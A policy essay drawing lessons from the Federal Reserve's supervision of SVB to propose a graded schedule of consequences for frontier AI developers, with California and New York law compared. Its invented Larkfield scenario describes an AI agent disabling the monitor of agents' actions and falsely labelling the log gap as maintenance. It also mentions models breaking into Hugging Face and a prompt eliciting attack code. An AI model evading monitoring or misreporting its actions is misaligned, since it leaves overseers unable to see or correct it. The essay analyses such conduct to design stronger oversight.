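The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work and, unusually, published the bank's confidential grades. The table below combines two chapters of that April 2023 review, one on its supervision of the bank and one titled *Additional Topics*. A "finding" is a formal criticism that the bank must correct.

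| Date | What supervisors did | Composite rating on file |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Gave SVB its fifth composite 2 in a row, with a 1 for liquidity and a 2 for everything else | 2 |
| June 2021 | Approved its parent's merger with Boston Private, a company with $10.5 billion in assets | 2 |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; considered a downgrade of the parent and postponed it | 2 |
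| February 2022 | Approved a further $1.8 billion investment in SVB's British subsidiary | 2 |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 2 |
| August 2022 | Cut management and the composite to 3, and liquidity to 2 | 3 |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest rate models; planned to cut sensitivity to market risk to 3 | 3 |
| 10 March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement memorandum when the bank failed | 3 |

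The August downgrade, seven months before SVB failed, did have legal consequences. Barr (2023), in *Bank Oversight*, his Senate testimony as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that SVB was no longer well managed and faced growth restrictions. But he added in a footnote that these applied only to expanding nonbank activities through mergers and acquisitions. SVB's danger came from securities and deposits it already had. By December, its clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion in 2022, so a limit on acquisitions restricted almost nothing.

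The downgrade would also have raised SVB's deposit insurance premium slightly. It moved the bank's weighted average component grade from 1.9 to 2.25, which adds about three points to a score that runs from 30 to 90. At current rates, those points add roughly one basis point to the premium, or $20 million a year on an assessment base of about $200 billion. The loss SVB announced in March 2023 was about 90 times as large.

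A composite rating of 3 also did not put the bank in troubled condition, so supervisors gained no control over its executives. The executives' bonuses depended on return on equity and shareholder returns, and the company paid some of those bonuses on the day the bank failed.

An order to hedge the securities, raise capital or prepare to borrow from the Federal Reserve would have addressed the danger directly. SVB had removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, and in 2022 it did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve. The draft memorandum would have required the bank to manage liquidity risk better, but supervisors spent more than seven months preparing it.

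The limits that followed SVB's downgrade were badly matched to the fault as well as late, so a faster downgrade alone would probably not have saved the bank. If examiners had cut the grade in November 2021, the same narrow limits would have applied nine months sooner. The limits might have stopped the British investment, but SVB would still have held the securities.

AI developers would be more exposed to this problem. A developer that produces a new frontier model every four months would produce two in the nine months between SVB's liquidity findings and its downgrade, and four in the 16 months between the findings and the bank's failure. The fault may also lie in a model already in use. Barring the next deployment would not recover stolen weights or stop criminals who have learned to misuse a current model.

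A developer is in an easier position than SVB in one respect, because it can switch off a hosted model within hours, whereas SVB couldn't sell its securities without taking the loss. Each downgrade should therefore come with an immediate measure that addresses the fault in the existing models, such as narrowing access to them or isolating them from the company's own systems, and slower penalties can follow.

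### Whether heavy consequences make examiners hesitate

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Its supervisors clearly saw problems, but that doesn't explain why they took so long to lower the grade.

Silicon Valley Bank's old grade was one reason its downgrade was delayed. In 2021 the bank outgrew the group of regional banks, and a team of about 20 people began to replace the eight or so who had supervised it. The bank had a rating of 2 when the new team took over. That autumn the team considered grading the parent company "deficient" for governance, but colleagues objected that the previous team had found the company satisfactory only months before. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* records that staff in Washington then issued a waiver, which delayed the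 grade so that the team could gather enough support for a downgrade.

Staff also told the reviewers that the burden of proof had shifted from banks to supervisors. No written policy required this, but staff felt pressure to collect more evidence than before. In one case they told SVB to expect an enforcement memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

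A second review, by the consulting firm Starling Advisory Group, reached a similar conclusion about examiners' behaviour. Bowman (2026) presented it in September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. Starling found that staff knew or should have known of SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, but thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk taking the wrong action. It was also unclear who had the authority to decide.

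The two reviews disagree about the cause. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive policy after 2018. Starling found that neither the looser rules nor directives from the former vice chair for supervision caused the delays, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called Starling's report an attempt to rewrite history. The Federal Reserve has not released the full text. Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Outsiders therefore can't judge which account is better, but both describe examiners who would not act until they were sure.

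Neither review establishes that examiners hesitated because a downgrade had heavy consequences, though there is some indirect evidence. Examiners issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021, which triggered no automatic penalty, but waited until the following August to change a grade that did trigger one. They also knew that a "deficient" grade for the parent would create a presumption of enforcement action. But examiners noticed weaknesses in SVB's management of interest rate risk in three successive examinations and at first gave only informal advice instead of issuing a finding, so they were evidently also cautious about steps with minor consequences for the bank.

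Nobody appears to have tested across many banks whether attaching consequences to grades slows downgrades. A researcher with access to confidential ratings could check whether downgrades became slower after each of the laws in which Congress added consequences, in 1991, 1999 and 2010. *Supervision Matters* (2026) notes that supervisors' tone also changes over the business cycle, which would complicate the comparison.

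The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to report monthly to the heads of supervision on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This makes it harder to leave a doubt unreported, although an examiner who fears being wrong may also fear reporting the doubt. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Bowman cited the review again on 30 November in testimony about restructuring supervision. She has also cut the supervision division by about 30 percent, which leaves fewer people to follow up on the doubts.

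A stronger remedy would be to lower a grade automatically if a serious finding remained open for 90 days, unless examiners gave written reasons for keeping it. At SVB, that would have set a deadline of 31 January 2022 for the liquidity findings, two days before the Federal Reserve approved the British investment. Some repairs need more than 90 days, so a firm that was keeping to an agreed plan should be able to get an extension.

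Examiners of AI developers would probably hesitate more than bank examiners to give a downgrade. A downgrade that delayed a major model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars and make national news, and the examiner might hope to work there one day. With only six developers, examiners would have few precedents to support a hard decision. A small first consequence, such as an extra inspection, would make the first downgrade easier to give. A developer that grew as fast as SVB should have to earn a new grade rather than keep the one it received when it was smaller.

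### A subjective grade that carries too much

Banks complain of the opposite, that examiners are too ready to give poor grades for management. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large banks, argues that the management component is uniquely subjective and has become detached from banks' financial condition. It says a bank that disobeys an examiner's wishes about how to run its business can get a poor management grade however strong its finances are. That grade lowers the composite, and the bank faces higher premiums and a bar on mergers. BPI also objects that management is counted twice, because examiners already consider it when they grade the other five components.

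BPI's complaint is more persuasive about mergers than about deposit insurance premiums. A management rating of 3 is enough by itself to end a bank's "well managed" status, but a small bank's premium rises sharply only when examiners also lower its composite rating.

The agencies' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 partly supports BPI, because it pointed to management as the most influential component. But in the Federal Register notice, the agencies don't say how much more influential it was, and they add that the correlations vary considerably over time. Management's influence also doesn't prove that examiners were wrong. If bad management causes most of a bank's other problems, the management grade should track the composite closely.

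The influence may also run the other way. The Independent Community Bankers of America surveyed its leading members in 2020, and its *Comment Letter to the Fed and FDIC on RFI Concerning CAMELS Ratings* (2020) quotes one who thought that bad loans automatically produced a poor management grade. Another said that examiners adjusted the components to get the composite they wanted. If so, the management grade and the composite would move together even though the management grade was not influencing the composite. Most of the bankers surveyed were content with the system, and 86 percent opposed scrapping it.

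SVB is a difficult case for BPI's argument. In August 2022 examiners graded it 3 for management and 2 for every other component, which marked it as a sound bank with poor management, and it failed seven months later. But the case also supports part of the argument, because the financial grades were too favourable. SVB had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, and a Federal Reserve report in June 2022 listed it among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. If examiners had relied more on those figures, they might have downgraded the financial components first.

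The findings suggest that examiners spread their attention widely. Of the 31 still open at the end, seven concerned liquidity or interest rates and about 13 concerned computer systems, data and access controls. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that examination had become something like management consulting, and that examiners needed to focus their existing powers on core financial risks.

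Clifford Rossi argues that measures of a bank's finances tend to show trouble as it happens or afterwards, while weak governance shows it in advance. His examples include SVB, Signature Bank, Washington Mutual and the near-collapse of Citi. Rossi would add a separate grade for risk management and use it to set insurance premiums. The grade would be based on evidence such as the number and severity of findings, turnover among senior risk staff and the qualifications of the board's risk committee.

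His examples are all banks that failed or nearly did. Judging how well weak management predicts trouble also requires counting the weakly managed banks that came to no harm. If 100 banks have a 3 for management and two fail, the grade may still be a useful warning, but a merger ban on all 100 restricts 98 banks that would have survived. Restricting that many sound banks might be acceptable if they are only barred from buying competitors, but too harsh if they are barred from lending.

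The proposed remedies follow from these diagnoses. BPI would abolish the management component or replace it with one covering only operational risks and control failures that may harm a bank's finances. Stephen Scott, who also worked on the Starling review, proposes in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (2026) to keep the judgment but have regulators and banks agree on what evidence and measures support it. Phillips, in *Litigating Supervisory Ratings*, would make it easier for banks to challenge their grades in court.

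AI developers would be much more exposed than banks to subjective grading, because nearly all of their grade would be a judgment about management. BPI's test of financial harm would not work for them, because a developer could have record revenue while nobody read its security alerts, and the people at risk would mostly be outsiders. Scott's approach would work better. A supervisor could agree in advance that a 2 for security requires, for instance, detecting at least nine of ten planted intrusions within an hour.

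With only six AI developers to grade, a single panel could grade them all and compare them directly, which would remove most of the inconsistency between strict and lenient examiners. But the whole panel could still share a mistaken idea of what matters. The supervisor could limit the damage from such a mistake by grading security, testing and internal use separately and tying each grade only to restrictions in that area.

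### What grades predict

The case for attaching consequences to a grade depends on whether the grade is accurate. The best recent evidence is *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. Their ratings also contain information that balance sheets lack, and predict failure especially well over the following year.

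A consequence attached to a grade often can't change much within a year. In the 1980s and early 1990s, more than a third of the banks that failed had been rated 1 or 2, the two best grades, two years earlier. A grade can be very accurate shortly before a failure and still give no warning of it earlier, when there is time to act.

Supervisors also help to bring about the events they predict. Correia and colleagues show that a bank usually fails because supervisors decide to close it based on its book equity (the accounting value of its owners' stake). Supervisors partly determine that figure too, since they can require a bank to recognise losses. Some of the ratings' accuracy therefore comes from the same officials giving a bank a poor grade and then closing it. The result also does not show that the management component supplies the extra information, so it supports the ratings as a whole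 more than it supports Rossi's argument.

The researchers also used differences in strictness between supervisors during the 2008 financial crisis to estimate the effects of strict supervision. Stricter supervisors made banks recognise more losses and pay smaller dividends, and closed failing banks sooner and more often. This lowered the FDIC's costs but also reduced credit. An early and severe response can therefore be worthwhile despite the reduction in credit, at least for banks already in trouble.

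There are too few AI developers and too few disasters to repeat this work. The consequences would also undermine any test of whether the grades were accurate. If a poorly graded developer had to isolate its models and then suffered no serious incident, it would be unclear whether the grade was wrong or the isolation had worked.

A supervisor could still learn from smaller events by requiring examiners to attach forecasts to each grade, such as the chance that the developer will have a serious security breach or fail an isolation test within six months. Four forecasts for each of six developers, twice a year, would produce 48 a year. Two or three years of forecasts would be enough to identify a badly overconfident examiner, though not to show that a grade of 4 predicts a catastrophe.

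Until there is better evidence, the least certain grades should have the most reversible consequences. Wrongly ordering an extra inspection wastes a few weeks of work, while wrongly imposing a long compute cap may put a developer permanently behind its competitors.

### Loosening the grade instead of its consequences

When regulators think a consequence is too harsh, they can soften it or make a good grade easier to get. Changing the consequence may require an act of Congress, because many consequences are set by statute. Agencies usually control the grading themselves, so grading is often easier to change.

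In November 2025, the Federal Reserve weakened the consequences of a single mild failing grade for the largest bank holding companies. It grades these companies separately from their banks, on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A company previously needed a satisfactory grade on all three to count as well managed. It can now keep that status with one "Deficient-1", the milder of the two failing grades. The Federal Reserve also dropped the presumption that a single Deficient-1 would lead to enforcement action.

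American Banker reported that by June 2026 roughly 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets were rated well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. The increase doesn't show how much the banks improved, because the test also changed. Suppose four of ten banks pass on all three measures, four fail one of them mildly and two do worse. The old test, which required a pass on all three, would count 40 percent of these banks as well managed, and the new one, which allows one mild failure, would count 80 percent.

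A reasonable argument for the new test is that a company with ample capital and liquidity is not obviously badly managed because it has one deficiency, yet the old rule treated it like a company that had failed on everything. But the new test treats the three measures as interchangeable. In August 2022 SVB's parent had satisfactory grades for capital and liquidity and a Deficient-1 for governance, so it would have passed the new test. It would still have faced restrictions, but only because its bank had a separate 3 for management, a grade that the FFIEC's revision will make harder to give.

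The change also affects every consequence attached to the status. If the Federal Reserve was concerned that companies had to wait too long to make harmless acquisitions, it could have approved more of them individually, as the law allows. Changing the test also removed a warning to the boards of companies with poor controls.

In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds on which examiners can issue findings, a step that comes before grading. Their new standards on material financial risks also limit supervisory lookbacks, according to Sanneh. Under the October 2025 proposal, examiners could formally criticize a practice only if it might materially harm a bank's finances or broke a banking law. This could affect grades without changing how they are defined. SVB's supervisors waited until they had enough findings to justify a downgrade, and examiners who are allowed fewer findings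 will take longer to reach that point.

The new standards might also help examiners notice a dangerous bond portfolio sooner by reducing the time they spend on missing paperwork. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring supervisors of large banks to assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators. Whether the new standards satisfy the forward-looking part depends on how examiners read "material financial risk" when no loss has yet appeared.

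Grades for AI developers would be more exposed to this failure too. Bank regulators who loosen a grade too far will eventually see more failures among well-graded banks, but an AI supervisor might see nothing until a disaster. The supervisor would also be under strong pressure to loosen its grades. If four of six developers had poor grades and could not release their models freely, they would all want an easier test, and a government worried about foreign competition might agree with them.

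Publishing the share of well-graded firms, as the Federal Reserve does, would help only a little, because with six developers a share of five-sixths almost identifies the one that failed. A better safeguard is to require the supervisor to grade every developer under both the old and new definitions for a year after any change in definition, and to give the results to a legislative committee in confidence. The committee could then see whether grades had risen because developers improved or because the definition changed. The law should also let the supervisor waive a particular restriction if it publishes its reasons, so that it has less need to change the grade.

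### Penalties that serve other ends

Officials may also use a consequence meant for safety to win an unrelated dispute. In the main AI example, which involved no grade, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

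In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

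Every developer that trains and updates its own models can influence how they behave. The government has reason to worry about this when its military depends on a model, but an ability that all the suppliers share doesn't explain why the Pentagon designated this one. The obvious difference is the argument about how the military may use Claude. The Pentagon could have dealt with that disagreement by buying from someone else.

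Bank supervision has a milder version of the problem. ICBA complained in 2020 that regulators used the management grade to punish banks for other things, including poor service to their communities, money-laundering violations and "reputational risk". A regulator could apply reputational risk to almost any unpopular customer. The banking agencies have since abandoned the concept, and in May the FFIEC proposed removing it from the rating scale. Removing a vague criterion is probably more effective than telling examiners to apply it fairly.

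AI developers are more exposed to unfair treatment than banks are. The government is a large customer of theirs as well as a potential supervisor, so it has disputes with them that have nothing to do with safety. A bank that suspects unfair treatment can point to its accounts and to hundreds of similar banks, but a developer has few competitors to compare itself with and may struggle to disprove an alleged fault that doesn't show up in its accounts. However, the largest developers can afford to sue and can attract public attention, which a small bank usually can't.

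An AI law could reduce the danger by listing the permitted grounds for a poor grade and excluding a company's public statements, its politics and the terms on which it sells to the government. The body that assigns grades should be separate from any department that buys AI models. Each downgrade should also come with a written standard that the supervisor must apply to every other developer, so that officials who wanted to punish one company would have to explain why its competitors had passed the same test.

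A right of appeal is less useful when institutions are afraid to use it. ICBA reports that small banks often choose not to appeal because they fear retaliation, and an AI developer that expects to need the supervisor's permission for its next model has the same reason not to. An independent panel could instead automatically review every downgrade to 3 or worse within about two weeks, while urgent safety measures stay in force, so that no developer has to decide whether to risk provoking its supervisor by appealing.

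## A worked schedule of consequences for an AI developer

A supervisor will find it harder to treat one developer unfairly if the consequences of every grade are in writing before anyone receives one. The schedule below is an illustration that no authority has adopted. Its numbers are examples to show how the parts fit together, because nobody has the data to derive better ones.

This schedule assumes that a legislature has created a supervisor with the same access to AI developers that bank examiners have to banks. Its examiners grade four components (security, testing, internal use of models, and incident response) from 1 to 5 and use their judgment to set a composite rating.

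| Composite | Levy, as a share of spending on AI research and development | Inspection | Deployment | Compute | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0.4% | Full examination every 6 months; visits at the start and end of each large training run | 30 days' notice of each new release | No limit; quarterly report on how the developer divides its compute | Developer reports the departure of a head of safety or security within 5 days |
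| 2 | About 0.8% | As for 1 | As for 1 | As for 1 | As for 1 |
| 3 | About 1.2% | Full examination every 3 months; follow-up visit when repairs are due | Approval for each new release; new models stay isolated until examiners have tested the isolation | Large training runs start only after a security check | As for 1, and no bonuses tied to release dates |
| 4 | About 1.6% | Examiners permanently on site | No new releases; *limits on current models* | No new large training runs; *research compute frozen at the average of the past two quarters for 6 months* | As for 3; *supervisor may object to candidates for three safety posts* |
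| 5 | About 2% | As for 4 | As for 4; *withdrawal of current models* | As for 4; *research compute only for safety, security and repairs* | As for 4; *an outside manager runs the repairs* |

The measures in italics need a separate written decision, and the rest follow automatically from the grade. At every grade, the developer needs approval before releasing a model above a set level of dangerous ability or publishing the weights of any model.

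A large training run is one that uses more than 10^26 operations, or one that the developer expects to produce a model that beats its best existing model on the supervisor's tests. The second criterion is necessary because better algorithms keep raising what a fixed number of operations can achieve. The levy column leaves out compulsory insurance because private cover is still too small for companies of this size.

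### The choices behind the table

Most of the automatic measures are ones the supervisor can reverse easily. For heavier measures, such as the freeze on research compute, an official has to sign the decision and give reasons. The ban on new releases at a rating of 4 is automatic even though it is harder to reverse, because a developer rated that poorly shouldn't be able to launch a model while officials debate what to do. The supervisor can waive any automatic measure if it publishes its reasons.

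Every downgrade also comes with an immediate order that addresses the specific fault, because the consequences in the columns are too general to do so. SVB's downgrade came with no such order.

The levy rate is 0.4 percent multiplied by the average of the four component grades, so it rises gradually, by 0.1 percentage points for each one-grade downgrade in a single component. The table assumes that all four components equal the composite. Half of any levy above the rate for a 2 goes into an account, and the developer gets it back when examiners verify the repairs.

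The requirement for releasing a model changes abruptly between ratings of 2 and 3, from giving notice to getting approval. A drafter could soften the change by lengthening the notice period as the average grade worsens, say to 45 days at 2.5, but at some point the schedule has to switch to approval. An independent panel therefore reviews every downgrade to 3 or worse within two weeks. The supervisor has 30 days to decide on an application for approval. If the supervisor misses the deadline, the developer can take the application to the same panel but can't treat silence as consent.

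The schedule gives a developer five days to put temporary protections in place after a serious finding and 90 days to finish the repair. A developer that is following an agreed plan can get another 90 days, for a total of 180, as in the bank rule. If it misses the deadline without an extension, its composite rating falls by one grade unless the examiners record why it should not.

To regain its grade, the developer reports that the repair is complete, and examiners test it within 14 days. If the repair passes, the grade changes the same day. If it then fails within a year, the finding reopens and the developer has only 30 days to fix it.

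The board and the chief executive learn every grade and finding. The public learns the composite grade once the panel has reviewed it, but not the component grades or the findings, because they could help an attacker. This is more open than bank practice because an AI developer has no depositors who might run. A developer with listed shares might have to tell investors about a long delay to a major product anyway. However, publicity may make examiners slower to downgrade.

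### A developer falls from 2 to 3

Larkfield is an invented company with annual revenue of $20 billion. It spends $10 billion a year on AI research and development and is rated 2 on every component, so its levy is $80 million a year. It plans to start a training run of 2×10^26 operations on 1 April. The run takes about 58 days on 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 at 40 percent utilization. Larkfield expects to release the model on 28 June and to earn an extra $2 billion a year from it, or about $5.5 million a day.

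On 12 February, an AI agent that repairs Larkfield's own software switches off the monitor that records agents' actions. It works unrecorded for six hours and labels the gap in the log as routine maintenance. A manager restarts the monitor, records the episode as an outage and tells nobody outside the team. The schedule requires a report to the supervisor within 72 hours.

Examiners find the gap on 3 March while sampling the raw logs. They give Larkfield until 8 March to stop agents from changing their own monitors. The research managers object that this would slow their work, at a cost of perhaps $5 million, and on 16 March the agents still have permission to change their monitors. The next day the examiners downgrade incident response to 4, internal use to 3 and the composite to 3. The supervisor also orders Larkfield to remove the permission that day, and the order stays in force during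 the panel's review.

Larkfield can keep selling its current models, continue its smaller experiments and buy more chips. It can't start the large run until examiners have checked that the weights will be secure and that no agent can interfere with the monitoring. The check takes two weeks, so the run starts on 15 April and ends on 12 June. The executives also lose the bonuses they were due for a June release.

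The remaining repairs have to be finished by 15 June. Larkfield must:

- install an alarm that reaches a person within 15 minutes whenever a monitor stops
- give the decision to report an incident to someone outside the research team
- search six months of logs for similar gaps.

Examiners will test the alarm by switching off ten monitors without warning, and at least nine alarms must reach someone in time.

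### What delay costs

The next table compares three outcomes. In the first, Larkfield reports on 1 June that it has finished, and the examiners restore its grade of 2 on 15 June. It filed its release papers when training ended, and those papers now count as its 30 days' notice. In the second, it needs the extension. The supervisor lets trusted customers use the model from 12 July and the public from 11 August, while the grade is still 3. In the third, examiners find on 15 June that agents can again change their monitors, and the composite falls to 4.

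| | Repairs on time | Repairs after an extension | Falls to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade improves | To 2 on 15 June | To 2 on 13 September | To 3 on 15 December |
| Public release | 12 July | 11 August | 14 January |
| Delay | 14 days | 44 days | 200 days |
| Sales delayed | $77 million | $241 million | $1.1 billion |
| Extra levy, before any refund | $7 million | $15 million | $40 million |

The third column assumes that the average component grade worsens from 2.75 to 3.5, which raises the levy to $140 million a year, and returns to 2.75 in December. The sales figures are rough because some customers would wait and buy later, while others would sign with a competitor and not come back.

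Delay costs Larkfield at least ten times as much as the levy in every case, so if a legislature would pass only one of these measures, a drafter should choose the approval requirement. The levy is still useful for regulating a developer with nothing to release.

At a grade of 4, Larkfield keeps its current customers unless the supervisor decides that its current models are dangerous. The new model stays in isolation, and the supervisor may freeze research compute. If Larkfield had planned to quadruple that compute in a year, the freeze would leave it with half the planned amount by December. Larkfield would also need the supervisor's non-objection to a new head of safety. Larkfield can recover to a 3 during the freeze, and the order allows some growth in compute as examiners verify each repair.

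The schedule also has to make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. If Larkfield had reported the incident in February and removed the permission within five days, it would have kept its rating of 2 and lost about $5 million in slower research. By hiding the incident, it risked losing that $5 million plus $84 million in delayed sales and extra levy, even if it then repaired everything on time. On these figures, hiding the incident saves money on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 6 percent.

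### An emergency fix

On 20 April, while Larkfield still has a grade of 3, an outside researcher shows that a simple prompt makes Larkfield's current model write working attack code. On 22 April Larkfield has a classifier that blocks the technique and switches it on without asking anyone. The schedule lets any developer, whatever its grade, tighten a safeguard immediately and gives it 24 hours to report the change.

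The classifier also blocks many harmless requests, so by 2 May Larkfield has retrained the model to refuse the attack without the classifier. The retrained model is also slightly better at programming, and it would normally need approval as a new release. The schedule has a faster procedure for emergencies. Examiners run their fixed set of tests within 48 hours, and the developer can release the fix if no score for a dangerous ability has risen by more than two points out of 100. Larkfield's score rises by one point, so it releases the retrained model on 4 May. If the score had risen by six points, Larkfield would have kept the classifier running and waited for ordinary approval.

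A developer might label an ordinary update an emergency to get it through the fast procedure. To discourage this, permission under that procedure lapses after 30 days unless the supervisor confirms it, and a false label counts as a serious finding. Developers also need approval to loosen a safeguard later, because otherwise they could tighten it for the examiners and relax it a week afterwards.

### What California and New York require

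The two state laws closest to this schedule are California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California's penalty section as given in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and the amending bill printed by the New York State Assembly (2026).

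| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
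| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it normally has to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours about any incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table.

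Larkfield's planned run would bring it under both laws even if all its earlier models were smaller, because the laws cover anyone who has begun training a model of that size. But neither law would cover a developer that kept every model below 10^26 operations, however capable its models were. That is a real possibility, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that.

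The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Larkfield incident injured nobody, so it would count only if the model deceived its developer to escape monitoring and in doing so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false maintenance label might satisfy the deception condition. If the agent had switched off the monitor and left the log blank, Larkfield would probably have had nothing to report. A supervisor that wants to learn about faults before they hurt anyone needs a broader definition.

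The penalties are small compared with the cost of delay, since Larkfield would lose $1 million in sales in about four and a half hours. If a single $1 million fine replaced the schedule, Larkfield would expect to save money by hiding the incident unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 83 percent. Prosecutors could raise the total by counting additional violations, such as a failure to follow the company's own framework.

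New York originally planned tougher rules. The earlier text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026). It also barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to another section on Counsel Stack. The 2026 amendment removed that ban before it took effect.

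### New York's bank supervisor

The RAISE Act makes the New York Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, the closest thing in the United States to a bank-style supervisor for AI developers. The department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act.

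Registration works somewhat like a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. But the office can't refuse a developer for poor safety, and its own penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment. Wiley reads the Act as also letting the attorney general seek the larger penalties for a missing statement.

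The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, so it could make developers report when they have finished a repair. It could also rank developers privately to decide whose reports to read first, which is close to what bank regulators wanted from their rating scale in 1979. But nothing in the Act lets it examine developers on a fixed cycle or attach consequences to a grade.

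The office is also new, having hired its first full-time employee only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The governor said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would bring New York closer to having the schedule's power to withdraw a model.

Illinois's frontier AI law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

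### Which parts need a new statute

| Column | What an authority can do now | What a contract or commitment could add | What needs a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Recover its costs from developers (New York, from 2027) | Customers insist that the developer carry insurance | A levy that rises as the grade worsens |
| Inspection | Collect reports and investigate suspected violations | Outside audits, with the full results going to a regulator | A right to examine every developer on a fixed cycle |
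| Deployment | Require a published report at release | A promise to hold back a model after a poor audit | Approval that depends on a grade |
| Compute | Use training compute to decide which developers the law covers | A cloud provider supplies chips only after a security check | A freeze on research compute |
| Managers | Protect employees who report dangers (California) | A board ends release bonuses | Power to object to candidates |

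The second column describes state powers. The European Commission can go further and have a dangerous model withdrawn, and the US government has used export controls to do the same, but neither power depends on a grade.

Investigation can be a serious power, because a subpoena can obtain the records an examiner would want. In August 2026 California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But this subpoena came more than a month after the incident became public, and an examiner is supposed to find the weakness before an incident happens.

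Both state laws penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so commitments written into a framework can be enforced. Suppose Larkfield's framework said that an outside auditor would grade it every six months, and that it would release no new model while it had a 3 unless the auditor agreed. If Larkfield broke the commitment on releases, the attorney general could sue. The auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House accord could do the grading, if the companies let them. This is the quickest way to try a version of the schedule, and it needs no new law.

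The promise wouldn't hold for long if Larkfield wanted to escape it. Larkfield could remove the promise from its framework and publish the change, with a justification, up to 30 days later. It would also weigh a fine of $1 million against a release worth $5.5 million a day. A contract with a cloud provider or a large customer might bind Larkfield more tightly, since the other side has to agree to any change and could sue for its own losses. But cloud providers earn money from large training runs and have little reason to insist on a delay.

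A compulsory version therefore needs a statute, and any state that passes one has to consider whether federal law might override it. Congress does not appear to have passed a law displacing SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. EPIC is right that a president can't repeal a state statute by order, but an agency can sometimes override state law, though only with authority from Congress.

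A state schedule could thus lose force partway through a developer's cure period. A federal statute would avoid that, and would keep a developer from getting a 2 in one state and a 3 in another. If Congress does not act, states could at least share what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The RAISE Act already lets New York's office pass incident reports to other government bodies, so a common file on each developer could exist before legislatures agreed on a common grade.
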